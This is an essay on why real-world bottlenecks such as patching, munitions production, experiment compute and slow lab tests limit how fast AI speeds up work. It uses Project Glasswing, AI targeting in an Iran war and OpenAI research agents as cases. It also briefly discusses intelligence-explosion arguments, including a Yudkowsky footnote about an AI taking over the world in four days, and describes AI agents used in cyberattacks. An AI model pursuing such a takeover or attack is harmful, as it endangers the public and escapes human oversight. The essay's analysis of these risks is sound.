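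People accept teenage drivers after a short test rather than 275 million miles of driving because they have long experience of how teenagers drive and can punish or insure against mistakes. They may also come to trust AI on less evidence, which would be a change in what people consent to rather than in how efficiently AI uses data.

In the 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan said that strong transfer from games or simulations to open-ended tasks would count against the speed limits. He said he would also be convinced by an agent that could reliably plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. These tests directly concern learning, but even an agent that planned without mistakes would have to wait for other people, such as the caterer, to reply.

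In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say an AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. The AI Futures Project thinks a superintelligent AI could help reduce the bureaucracy, for instance by influencing officials.

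By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they now ask how each bottleneck might be eased. For example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators might work differently.

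This is close to what Amodei says about limits that loosen over time. But Kapoor and colleagues use his prediction of a compressed century as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks, which is a little unfair because his essay lists five of them. They disagree mainly about how fast the limits will loosen. Amodei expects it to happen within a decade, while Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their original essay that they expected it to take decades.

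Each side explains some of the delays in the table better than the other. When one person or company can act alone, the boldest adopter sets the pace. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion, and an AI company can use its own model to write code, without waiting for slower adopters. Similarly, the many organisations that take weeks longer to install a security fix don't delay the others. The speed limits explain much more about clinical trials, power lines and lawsuits, where even an eager user needs other people's bodies, land or agreement.

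Neither theory says much about the queue for turbines. The boldest data centre builder has already ordered one, and so have its rivals.

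## Three cases where AI sped up the work and something else set the pace

AI finds software security flaws faster than people can fix them. Unfixed flaws pile up with the volunteers who maintain free software, forming a queue much like the one for turbines. AI has also sped up some parts of military targeting and AI research more than others.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The aim was to find security flaws in important software before attackers had equally good tools. After a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

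Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws to their maintainers and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures from its public dashboard quoted in Openwall (2026). The partners' 10,000 flaws are a separate count, so 97 out of 10,000 is not the share fixed.

Anthropic (2026) updated the open-source figures in November:

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
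|---|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people reviewed | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Flaws that reviewers confirmed | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms do most of the checking. By November they had examined only about a sixth of the candidates and confirmed 94% of those. They gave priority to the flaws that looked most serious, so the other candidates may be less reliable. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

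Between the two dates, Claude found about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21, and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

The slow steps all need people. A reviewer has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check whether someone has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. After the patch comes out, users still have to install it. The table counts all 629 patches as finished, whether or not anyone has installed them.

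### Doubts about the figures

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches. He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

The timing of the reports explains some of the delay in patching, but not most of it. In May most of the reports were recent, and by convention whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before publishing it. But even if all 629 patches made by November were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early flaws would still have had no patch more than five months later, unless many were duplicates.

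Withholding the details of an unpatched flaw is also normal, because publishing them would help attackers. Anthropic instead publishes a ledger of coded entries, which outsiders can check against the details once it releases them. Nearly five months into the project, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ledger with the dashboard and found 202 fixes in one and 421 in the other. Garrity, who works for a company that sells information about software flaws, couldn't reconcile the two counts.

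Garrity also found that Claude overstated how serious the flaws were. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers graded, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In November, Anthropic lowered its totals for reported flaws after finding that it had counted many of them more than once.

Schneier was right to distrust the counts, though the security firms' reviews make it unlikely that most of the flaws are imaginary. Even if only half of the flaws called serious really are, maintainers are getting far more reports than they can handle.

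### Where faster searching paid

Organisations that could fix their own code gained the most. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times more than it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteers.

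Some large open-source projects have kept up too. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Many companies pay engineers to work on Linux, but a small library with one unpaid maintainer has no such help, even if thousands of products depend on it.

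Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that the company will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them, and getting the patches installed.

### Why slow patching helps attackers

Suppose a defender finds a flaw today and needs 90 days to get a patch written and installed everywhere. If attackers would take 60 days to find the same flaw and learn to exploit it, they have 30 days to use it. If AI cuts their 60 days to one, they have 89 days, even though the defender is no slower. To cut the attackers' time back to about 30 days, the defender would have to patch everything within a month.

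Attackers have fewer people to wait for. They don't need a maintainer's agreement or a customer's permission to restart a server, and they need only one flaw that somebody has left open. They also find out quickly whether an attack worked, a point Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes in a blog post described by Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An automated system can check the result and try again, whereas a defender who changes a setting may never learn whether the change prevented anything.

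Mistakes also do more harm to defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker no harm, but a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Johnson (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that American policymakers were already worried in November about outages that mass patching seems to have partly caused. Installing every patch at once without testing it would therefore shorten the time systems are exposed to attack but add a risk of outages.

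On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using security-testing software and cheap open models. According to the agency, they can now find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, in which an AI agent found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes with very little instruction.

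The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses used in these attacks were new. Organisations could have dealt with nearly all of them through ordinary good practice. The attacks show how AI shortens the time that a neglected weakness stays harmless, but they don't show that attackers rediscovered flaws from the Glasswing backlog that Claude found. As late as 3 November, experts had not seen attackers exploiting flaws at a rate to match the surge in discoveries.

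The agency also says that the attacks leave a lot of traces because the machine tries everything, though future tools may be stealthier. Someone still has to respond to the traces. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reported in December that some firms couldn't take on more victims, although not everyone in the industry agreed that there was a shortage.

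### Choosing targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American commanders used the Maven Smart System, software made mainly by Palantir, to help choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined satellite and drone pictures, radar signals and intercepted messages into one map. It then suggested targets, the unit best placed to strike each one and the weapon to use. After a strike, it could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

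Nobody has published a proper measurement of how much time this saved. The clearest figure comes from a former NATO general involved with Maven, who is quoted in The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* as saying that work that once took dozens of people tens of hours could take two minutes. If the old process took 20 hours, that is 600 times faster. A European general told the magazine that targeting had gone from 10 targets a day to 300, and that the aim was 3,000. These figures are the impressions of people who helped build or use such systems, and they may describe the best cases.

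American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck more than 750. Much of that speed came from slow work done earlier. Park points out in *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* that the Americans were working from a list they had kept for years. Israel also had a bank of thousands of targets, with a weapon already chosen for each. Some commentators took the first day's strikes as proof of what AI could do, but the earlier work makes it hard to know how much AI added.

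After the tenth day, American strikes settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The original list was also running out, so planners had to identify each new target, verify it and work out how to attack it. The total over the first 38 days was more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day.

Choosing a target faster doesn't get a plane there much sooner if the plane flies on a schedule set in advance. Planners typically assign aircraft to targets two days ahead. Suppose selecting a target takes 20 hours and the strike comes 48 hours later. Selecting it in two minutes cuts the total from 68 hours to about 48, which is only 1.4 times faster. Saving those 20 hours makes little difference when the target is a bridge or a factory.

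A missile launcher on a truck, by contrast, may drive away within the hour. If an aircraft is already overhead, deciding in two minutes rather than 20 hours can allow it to destroy the launcher before it leaves.

### What the early speed bought

Each launcher the coalition destroyed in the first days couldn't fire later. *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, estimates that after the fifth day Iran's daily drone attacks fell by about 83% and its missile attacks by about 90%. Bombing also weakened Iran's air defences, so American planes could fly closer and drop bombs costing under $100,000 each instead of firing missiles that cost about $3.5 million.

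This mattered because the coalition was using defensive missiles far faster than factories could replace them. American and Gulf forces fired 943 Patriot interceptors in the first 96 hours, equal to 18 months of output at the production rate of 620 a year. If Iran had kept firing, say, 100 missiles a day and the defenders had fired two Patriots at each, every extra day would have used up almost four more months of production.

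The strikes may not be the only cause of the fall. Park suggests that attacks on Iran's leaders may also have disrupted its chain of command, and that Iran may have been saving its remaining missiles.

### What speed couldn't replace

Faster targeting doesn't speed up the production of Patriot missiles, which FPRI says is limited by the part Boeing assembles to guide the missile to its target. FPRI also estimates that the coalition fired 375 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first four days, which would take 53 months to replace at 85 a year. Israel used more than half its Arrow interceptors, which would take about 32 months to replace. Only one American plant makes the chemical that helps solid rocket fuel burn, so a fault there would delay Patriots and many other missiles.

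The shortages didn't stop the bombing. Of the 35 types of munition in the analysis, 21 were still plentiful, including ordinary bombs. Most of the scarce ones were for protecting bases and cities or striking from long range. Planes and crews limited how much the coalition could attack each day. It could keep attacking only while it had enough interceptors, unless it accepted more risk at home.

Paying for more production also takes time to work. RUSI's later *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* counts 11,294 munitions, costing about $26 billion. None of the defence firms interviewed for the paper had sped up production, because the government had not yet placed funded orders. Some firms had previously expanded on promises of money that never arrived.

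The same authors expected the American military to run out of THAAD interceptors, which destroy missiles at high altitude, within about a month, but it didn't. Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that about 250 were left after a ceasefire and then renewed fighting, along with fewer than 1,000 Patriots. Such forecasts are based on both sides firing at a constant rate, and Iran had slowed down. Still, stocks were low enough that commanders might have to let some missiles through, and the United States would have fewer interceptors for a war with China.

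Nor did striking quickly settle the war. After three weeks, Iran was still attacking its neighbours and showed little interest in a ceasefire.

### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American investigators found that the United States was responsible. The building had once been part of a naval base next door, and the military's information was apparently out of date.

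People disagree about what part AI played, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Klare describes a preliminary military assessment in which the school ended up on an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. But officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also blames old data and careless checking, though it says AI tools almost certainly helped with some part of the strike.

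Whatever software was involved, choosing the target faster could not have corrected information that was years out of date. Someone had to look at the building again. A better system for finding targets makes the list more out of date unless checking speeds up too. If ten analysts can each recheck five sites a day, they get through a list of 10,000 sites every 200 days, so a typical entry was last checked 100 days ago. If software adds another 10,000 sites and nobody hires more analysts, that rises to 200 days.

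The Pentagon had instead cut the number of staff who work on protecting civilians by 90%, an official told The Economist. An Israeli analyst described the same problem in Gaza, where Hamas had moved out of some buildings on the list and families had moved in. AI could help with rechecking, for instance by comparing new satellite pictures with old ones, but only if someone used it for that. One officer said such systems tend to recognise civilian sites better than a harried analyst does.

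### AI agents as research assistants

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, the use that matters most for forecasts of very rapid AI progress. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated how often its agents could finish, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users.

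These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the agents weren't doing 46% of OpenAI's research. A success rate also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a task takes three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour and the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch. With a 23% success rate, the average task takes 2.8 hours of the researcher's time, barely less than by hand. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, which is 1.4 times faster. Further gains in reliability would help more than the first ones did, because the first ones mostly made up for the time spent checking.

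Monitoring is one research job where reacting quickly is clearly valuable. If a training run on 1,000 chips goes wrong at midnight and a researcher notices at nine in the morning, the company has wasted 9,000 chip-hours. An agent that notices within a minute saves nearly all of them.

Other research tasks lead to an experiment that takes a fixed amount of time. Say a laboratory has 1,000 chips, and testing an idea means training a model on 100 of them for ten days. It can run ten tests at a time, so it gets one result a day on average. If agents raise the supply of ideas from one a day to a hundred, the laboratory still gets one result a day, and 99 ideas join the queue each day.

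Buying ten times as many chips would give it ten results a day, but each result would still take ten days. It could instead spread each test over more chips to finish the test sooner, up to the point where the chips spend too much time exchanging data.

The agents need chips too. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. If a chip cost $3 an hour to rent, that money would rent 33 chips around the clock for experiments.

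### Does computing power cap the speed-up?

Researchers disagree about how far extra research effort, from people or AI, can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. They usually frame the question in terms of the elasticity of substitution, σ, between the two inputs, the same measure Jones and Tonetti used to describe weak links in the economy.

If the two inputs start out equally important, and computing power stays fixed while research effort grows without limit, a standard economic model puts the greatest possible speed-up at

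2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

when σ is below 1. Above 1 there is no limit.

| σ | Speed-up from 10 times the effort | From 1,000 times | From unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 16.6 | 512 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

With ten times the effort, a σ of 0.8 and a σ of 0.9 give almost the same speed-up. With unlimited effort, 0.8 allows 16-fold progress and 0.9 allows 512-fold. We could easily fail to distinguish these values using data from companies that have grown tenfold, yet a forecast about millions of AI researchers would depend on which was right.

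Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each changed their mix of researchers and computing power as the relative cost of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can largely substitute for extra computing power.

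In their second model, useful experiments have to be close in size to the best current models. Those models have grown enormously, so a given amount of computing power is now enough for far fewer such experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, so it is best read as about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips. Data from the same four companies therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table, depending on how large an experiment has to be.

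Davidson (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, doubts that the bottleneck would limit progress early on. Economists' estimates of σ mostly come from modest changes in the mix of workers and machines, and may not hold when one input grows a thousandfold. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. And if progress depended on experiments near the size of the best models, it should have slowed as those experiments became harder to run, but Davidson sees no such slowdown in the record. Davidson accepts that computing power could become the limit later.

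That last argument from history is good but not decisive, because the companies were also hiring quickly, and the added researchers may have hidden the effect of each researcher having fewer large experiments.

Newer work gives some support to those who think size matters. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of the main improvements on small models, plus estimates for the rest, explained less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with model size.

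A laboratory that tested every idea at one small size could therefore reject its best one. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with size by training a series of fairly small models. A human or AI researcher who thought to do the same could have seen the transformer's promise without paying for a full-sized run.

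## Whether better thinking can replace waiting for results

The small training runs that revealed the transformer's advantage replaced a far more expensive test. If a clever enough mind could always find such a substitute, waiting for results would hardly limit it.

### Kelly's case against thinkism

In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) argues that solving a problem takes work as well as intelligence, so he expects "not much" to happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears. He disputes a story popular among people who expected AI to transform the world almost overnight. In that story, the AI takes only hours to work out how artificial proteins fold, then emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it has the ingredients of a tiny machine that can build better machines.

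He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Getting them requires experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

Kelly argues that someone still has to check a fast simulation against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. This is not always true. A star like the Sun lasts about ten billion years, but astronomers have tested their models of such stars by comparing many stars of different ages. This method is less reliable for people, because today's 40-year-olds grew up with different food, medicine and smoking habits from today's 70-year-olds.

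*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, accepts that models need physical testing but points out that people can reuse a model once they have tested it. Engineers, for example, don't build a trial bridge before every real one. It also argues that people often overlook what they could already do. The ancient Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-recorded flights came in 1783.

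### Fast minds and slow instruments

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the problem more weight than the story Kelly attacks does. Yudkowsky describes time as the chance for events to happen one after another. He notes that Intel hasn't doubled its research staff to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because its most valuable discoveries have to build on earlier ones. A 2013 processor could carry out about 100 trillion sequential steps a day, but scientific instruments have improved more slowly than computers, so very fast researchers would soon be waiting for robotic hands to finish their experiments.

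How long faster researchers would wait for results depends on the field. In 2013 theoretical mathematicians needed little except time to think. Particle physicists need accelerators, which are slow and expensive to build. Doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time". *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast for AI. A computer can often check a candidate solution to a mathematical problem immediately and with very little computation, so AI systems have improved on decades-old results by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. Tests in biomedicine are slow and expensive, and each one settles only part of the question.

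Yudkowsky thinks people, rather than instruments, hold back most research. Most laboratories close at night, while astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their machines. If instruments were the bottleneck, he reasons, nobody would leave them idle while researchers slept.

The argument is clever, but experiments can continue after people leave the laboratory for the night. Biologists often start a culture in the evening so that the cells will be ready by morning. The people who go home also do much of the handling of samples, so the laboratory may be limited by manual labor rather than by thinking.

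Yudkowsky then follows the argument through several replies. Instruments may be slow today partly because human thinking would still limit the pace of research if they were faster. Once minds are fast, people will invest in faster instruments. But these take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite, so a fast AI could still spend a long time waiting. The wait would be shorter if the AI could infer a great deal from existing data. If it could predict a protein's shape by thought alone, he suggests, molecular machines might follow very soon.

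In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 provided a partial test of that last step by predicting many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It had learned from roughly 170,000 structures that researchers had collected over about 50 years. Six years later, nobody has built the molecular factories that Yudkowsky had in mind. Predicting shapes was clearly not the only obstacle, but this doesn't refute a claim about superintelligence, because AlphaFold is a specialised tool.

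Yudkowsky concludes that a fast AI may well have to wait for its instruments, though perhaps not for long by human standards. He compares such an AI to a high-speed civilisation locked in a box with slow internet access. In a joking footnote, an AI that took over the world in four days complains that it had to wait 20,000 subjective years for its proteins to arrive. The four-day timeline assumes that one quick delivery is enough for the takeover.

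### What old data can settle

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to avoid or shorten an experiment. One is to find the answer in existing observations. Their main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They put the wait for a test on new data at eight years, ending with the solar eclipse of 1919, and argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory earlier because it explained Mercury's orbit.

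The eight-year wait is misleading because Einstein didn't finish the theory until November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1911, he had used an unfinished version to predict that the Sun would bend starlight by about half the correct amount. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending in 1912, and war spoiled another in 1914. A good measurement would have contradicted his prediction, but he corrected it by thinking further, without new data. That correction supports the supplement's case more than the eight-year wait does.

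The supplement is right about Mercury. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's equations gave that figure without any adjustable parameters.

Reasoning from existing data can lead to a correct prediction in one case and a wrong one in another, so predictions still need to be checked by observation. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place on the first night they looked. In 1859 Le Verrier used similar reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit, and astronomers spent decades looking for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

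A better thinker in 1859 might have doubted Newton's theory of gravity instead of proposing an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. But an unseen planet had recently explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers had to search the sky to learn that the same explanation didn't work for Mercury.

### Quicker, cheaper and combined tests

Another way to shorten the wait is to replace a slow test with a faster one. From the late 1990s, American regulators accepted a drop in the amount of virus in the blood as evidence that an HIV drug worked. Drug companies could get an answer within months, without waiting for patients to fall ill or die.

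Heart doctors relied on a similar shortcut. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a trial of two of these drugs reported in 1989, 7.7% of the patients taking them died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% of those on a placebo. Doctors could quickly confirm that the drugs suppressed irregular beats, but they needed the longer trial to find out that the drugs were killing people.

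The supplement also suggests running many quick, unreliable tests at once. If 100 tests each have a typical error of 10% and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1%. But if every test reads 5% too high, the average of even a million tests will also be 5% too high.

Drug companies use this approach on a large scale. *Think Twice* describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. But some chemicals interfere with the tests. Curcumin, from turmeric, looks active in many laboratory tests, partly because it glows and sticks to many proteins. Chemists who reviewed the evidence in 2017, after more than 120 clinical trials of curcumin, found no convincing success.

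Researchers can also answer several questions with one experiment. In a trial reported in 1988, doctors gave about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks aspirin alone, a clot-dissolving drug alone, both or neither. By comparing the four groups, they learned that each drug cut deaths by about a quarter and that the two worked better together. Two separate trials of the same size would have needed twice as many patients and couldn't have tested the combination.

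In an American trial in the 1990s, people at high risk of lung cancer took either beta-carotene and vitamin A together or a placebo. Those who took the supplements developed 28% more lung cancer. Because nobody took just one of the two supplements, thinking harder about the results could not show which one caused the increase. A Finnish trial had tested beta-carotene with and without vitamin E, and its results suggested that beta-carotene was the cause.

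### Building for every answer

The supplement's most radical suggestion is to skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Its example is GPS satellites, which it describes as carrying two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

In 1977 engineers launched a test satellite with an atomic clock that, according to Einstein's theories, would gain about 38 microseconds a day in orbit. Some people on the project doubted this, so the engineers included a device that could correct the clock and left it switched off. They measured the clock for about 20 days, found that the prediction was right to within 1%, and switched on the correction. They still ran the experiment, but they didn't have to wait for its result before building and launching the satellite.

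This works well for one uncertainty with two possible answers. Ten such uncertainties have 1,024 combinations of answers, and few machines can handle them all.

The designers also have to think of the right answer in advance. In 1976, NASA's two Viking landers carried three experiments to look for life on Mars. One gave the result scientists had expected from living things, but a separate instrument found no sign of Martian organic molecules. Nobody had designed the instruments with perchlorate in mind, a salt that could have destroyed such molecules when Viking heated the soil. A later lander found perchlorate on Mars in 2008, 32 years after the Viking experiments.

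### What sped up the Human Genome Project

The supplement presents the Human Genome Project as a case of clever people repeatedly removing bottlenecks. It correctly says that the project finished two years early and $300 million below its $3 billion budget, but it wrongly says that most of the mapping happened in the last two years. Researchers increased the share of the genome they had sequenced from about 10% to over 90% in the roughly 15 months ending in June 2000. They spent most of the remaining three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

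Faster sequencing machines, more money and competition from a private company made much of that burst possible. The work was also unusually easy to divide, since one team could read chromosome 7 without waiting for another to finish chromosome 4. Even so, the project took 12.5 years instead of the planned 15, a speed-up of 1.2 times.

Computing helped researchers fit millions of short DNA fragments together, but it couldn't place long repeated stretches of the human genome whose fragments all looked the same. Better thinking alone couldn't fill those gaps, so about 8% of the genome stayed unread until 2022, when researchers used machines that could read much longer pieces.

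### A million trials in four rounds

A planner can also save time by waiting for results less often. Suppose the furniture company has two catalogues and a million customers, and each customer takes a month to order. The company would need about 83,000 years if it waited for every reply before choosing the next customer's catalogue, but four months if it mailed the catalogues in four rounds and waited for replies only after each round.

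In a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. Their loss, called *regret*, is how much less they earn than they would have by picking the option with the highest average payoff every time.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, worked out how the loss depends on the number of rounds. With *T* trials and immediate feedback, the worst-case loss grows like √*T*. With *M* well-chosen rounds, it grows like

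*T*^(1/(2 − 2^(1−*M*)))

Suppose that profit per customer typically varies by about £1, and that one catalogue earns up to £1 more per customer than the other. For a million customers, the formula gives these figures:

| Number of rounds | Approximate worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000,000 |
| 2 | £10,000 |
| 3 | £2,700 |
| 4 | £1,600 |
| 5 | £1,250 |
| A new decision after every customer | £1,000 |

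The figures leave out constants and slowly growing factors, so they are useful for comparing the rows but not for forecasting a real loss. They fall very quickly at first. The company needs only about log log *T* rounds to get close to the bottom row. In base 2, that is a little over four rounds for a million customers and a little over five for a trillion.

The four-round plan keeps the loss in each round to about £1,600 or less by starting small. The company checks its results after about 1,600, 63,000 and 400,000 customers. The first round can't lose much because it includes few people. After *n* customers, the company can detect a difference of roughly £1/√*n* per customer, which is 2.5p after the first round. If it still can't tell which catalogue is better, choosing the wrong one must cost less than about 2.5p a customer, so it can safely send out about 61,000 more. By the last round,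 any difference it has missed is worth less than a fifth of a penny per customer.

Equal rounds work much worse. If the first round included 250,000 customers and the company split them evenly, it could lose £125,000 before seeing any results.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options. They also proved that letting the chooser use earlier results to decide when each round ends makes essentially no difference. In their simulations with three options and 50,000 trials, four rounds did nearly as well as reacting after every trial.

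Medical researchers could save years this way. Perchet and colleagues consider a study that measures patients' health six months after treatment. Their method would take 1.5 years, while a standard bandit method could need 56 rounds, or 28 years. Adjusting the experiment in real time would add very little in a problem like this one, though Kelly's *Speculations on the Future of the Scientific Method* looks forward to such experiments replacing today's "batch-mode science".

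### When a few rounds aren't enough

The table covers the worst case, in which the options are hard to tell apart. If one catalogue is obviously worse, a company with immediate feedback can drop it after a handful of customers, while a company working in rounds has to finish the first round. Under the bound that Perchet and colleagues give for such cases, a company working in four rounds can lose about 16 times as much as one with immediate feedback, and it needs about 11 rounds to bring that ratio below three. According to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019), a number of rounds proportional to log *T*, which is still far fewer than a million, is enough to match the best possible rate.

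The result also assumes that average payoffs stay the same. The last round of the four-round plan includes about 600,000 customers. If their tastes changed just after the round began, the company would send all of them the wrong catalogue before noticing. When the correlation time is shorter than a round, frequent feedback is valuable again. The company must also be able to print and post 600,000 catalogues at once, and a doctor with one patient can't run large rounds.

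Most importantly, the company knows from the start what its options are. In much of science, researchers can't even design the second experiment until they have the result of the first. Suppose a chemical recipe has 20 steps, with two possible methods for each. A chemist can tell whether a step worked only if every earlier step did, and each round of tests takes a week. These are some of the ways to find the right recipe:

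| Steps tested in each round | Tests in each round | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 weeks |
| 5 | 32 | 4 weeks |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 week |

Testing five steps together saves 16 weeks and raises the number of tests only from 40 to 128. Saving three more weeks takes over a million tests. Better thinking can help, because a chemist who guesses well can skip most of the tests, but the guesses have to be extremely good. If the chemist picks the right method for each step 90% of the time, the chance of getting all 20 steps right on the first attempt is 12%. At 99%, the chance is 82%.

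### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories are designed to shorten every part of the cycle. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how they work. A program uses its current model to choose the next experiments and writes instructions for robots to run them. It then analyses the results, updates the model and starts again.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and Kuo, 2025) reviewed how many experiments self-driving labs save. The median lab needed one-sixth as many experiments to reach its goal as a simpler reference strategy did, and the saving tended to increase with the number of ingredients or settings to adjust.

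Doing fewer experiments doesn't always save time. Suppose random testing needs 60 experiments, while an automated system needs only ten but must have each result before choosing the next experiment. If each experiment takes a day and the laboratory can run 60 at once, random testing takes one day and the automated system takes ten. The automated system is faster when the laboratory can run only a few experiments at once, and it uses less material in either case.

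Ginkgo Bioworks connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper mixture for making proteins outside living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds of feedback, running many tests in parallel and averaging about 6,000 a round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the best mixture cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record and produced 27% more protein per litre.

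R&D World reports that the project took six months, so each round averaged about a month. Reactions of this kind usually finish within a day, so most of the month must have gone to other work, such as preparing materials and setting up the robots. A model that thought a thousand times faster would have saved little of that time. The figures don't show how long human scientists would have needed with the same robots.

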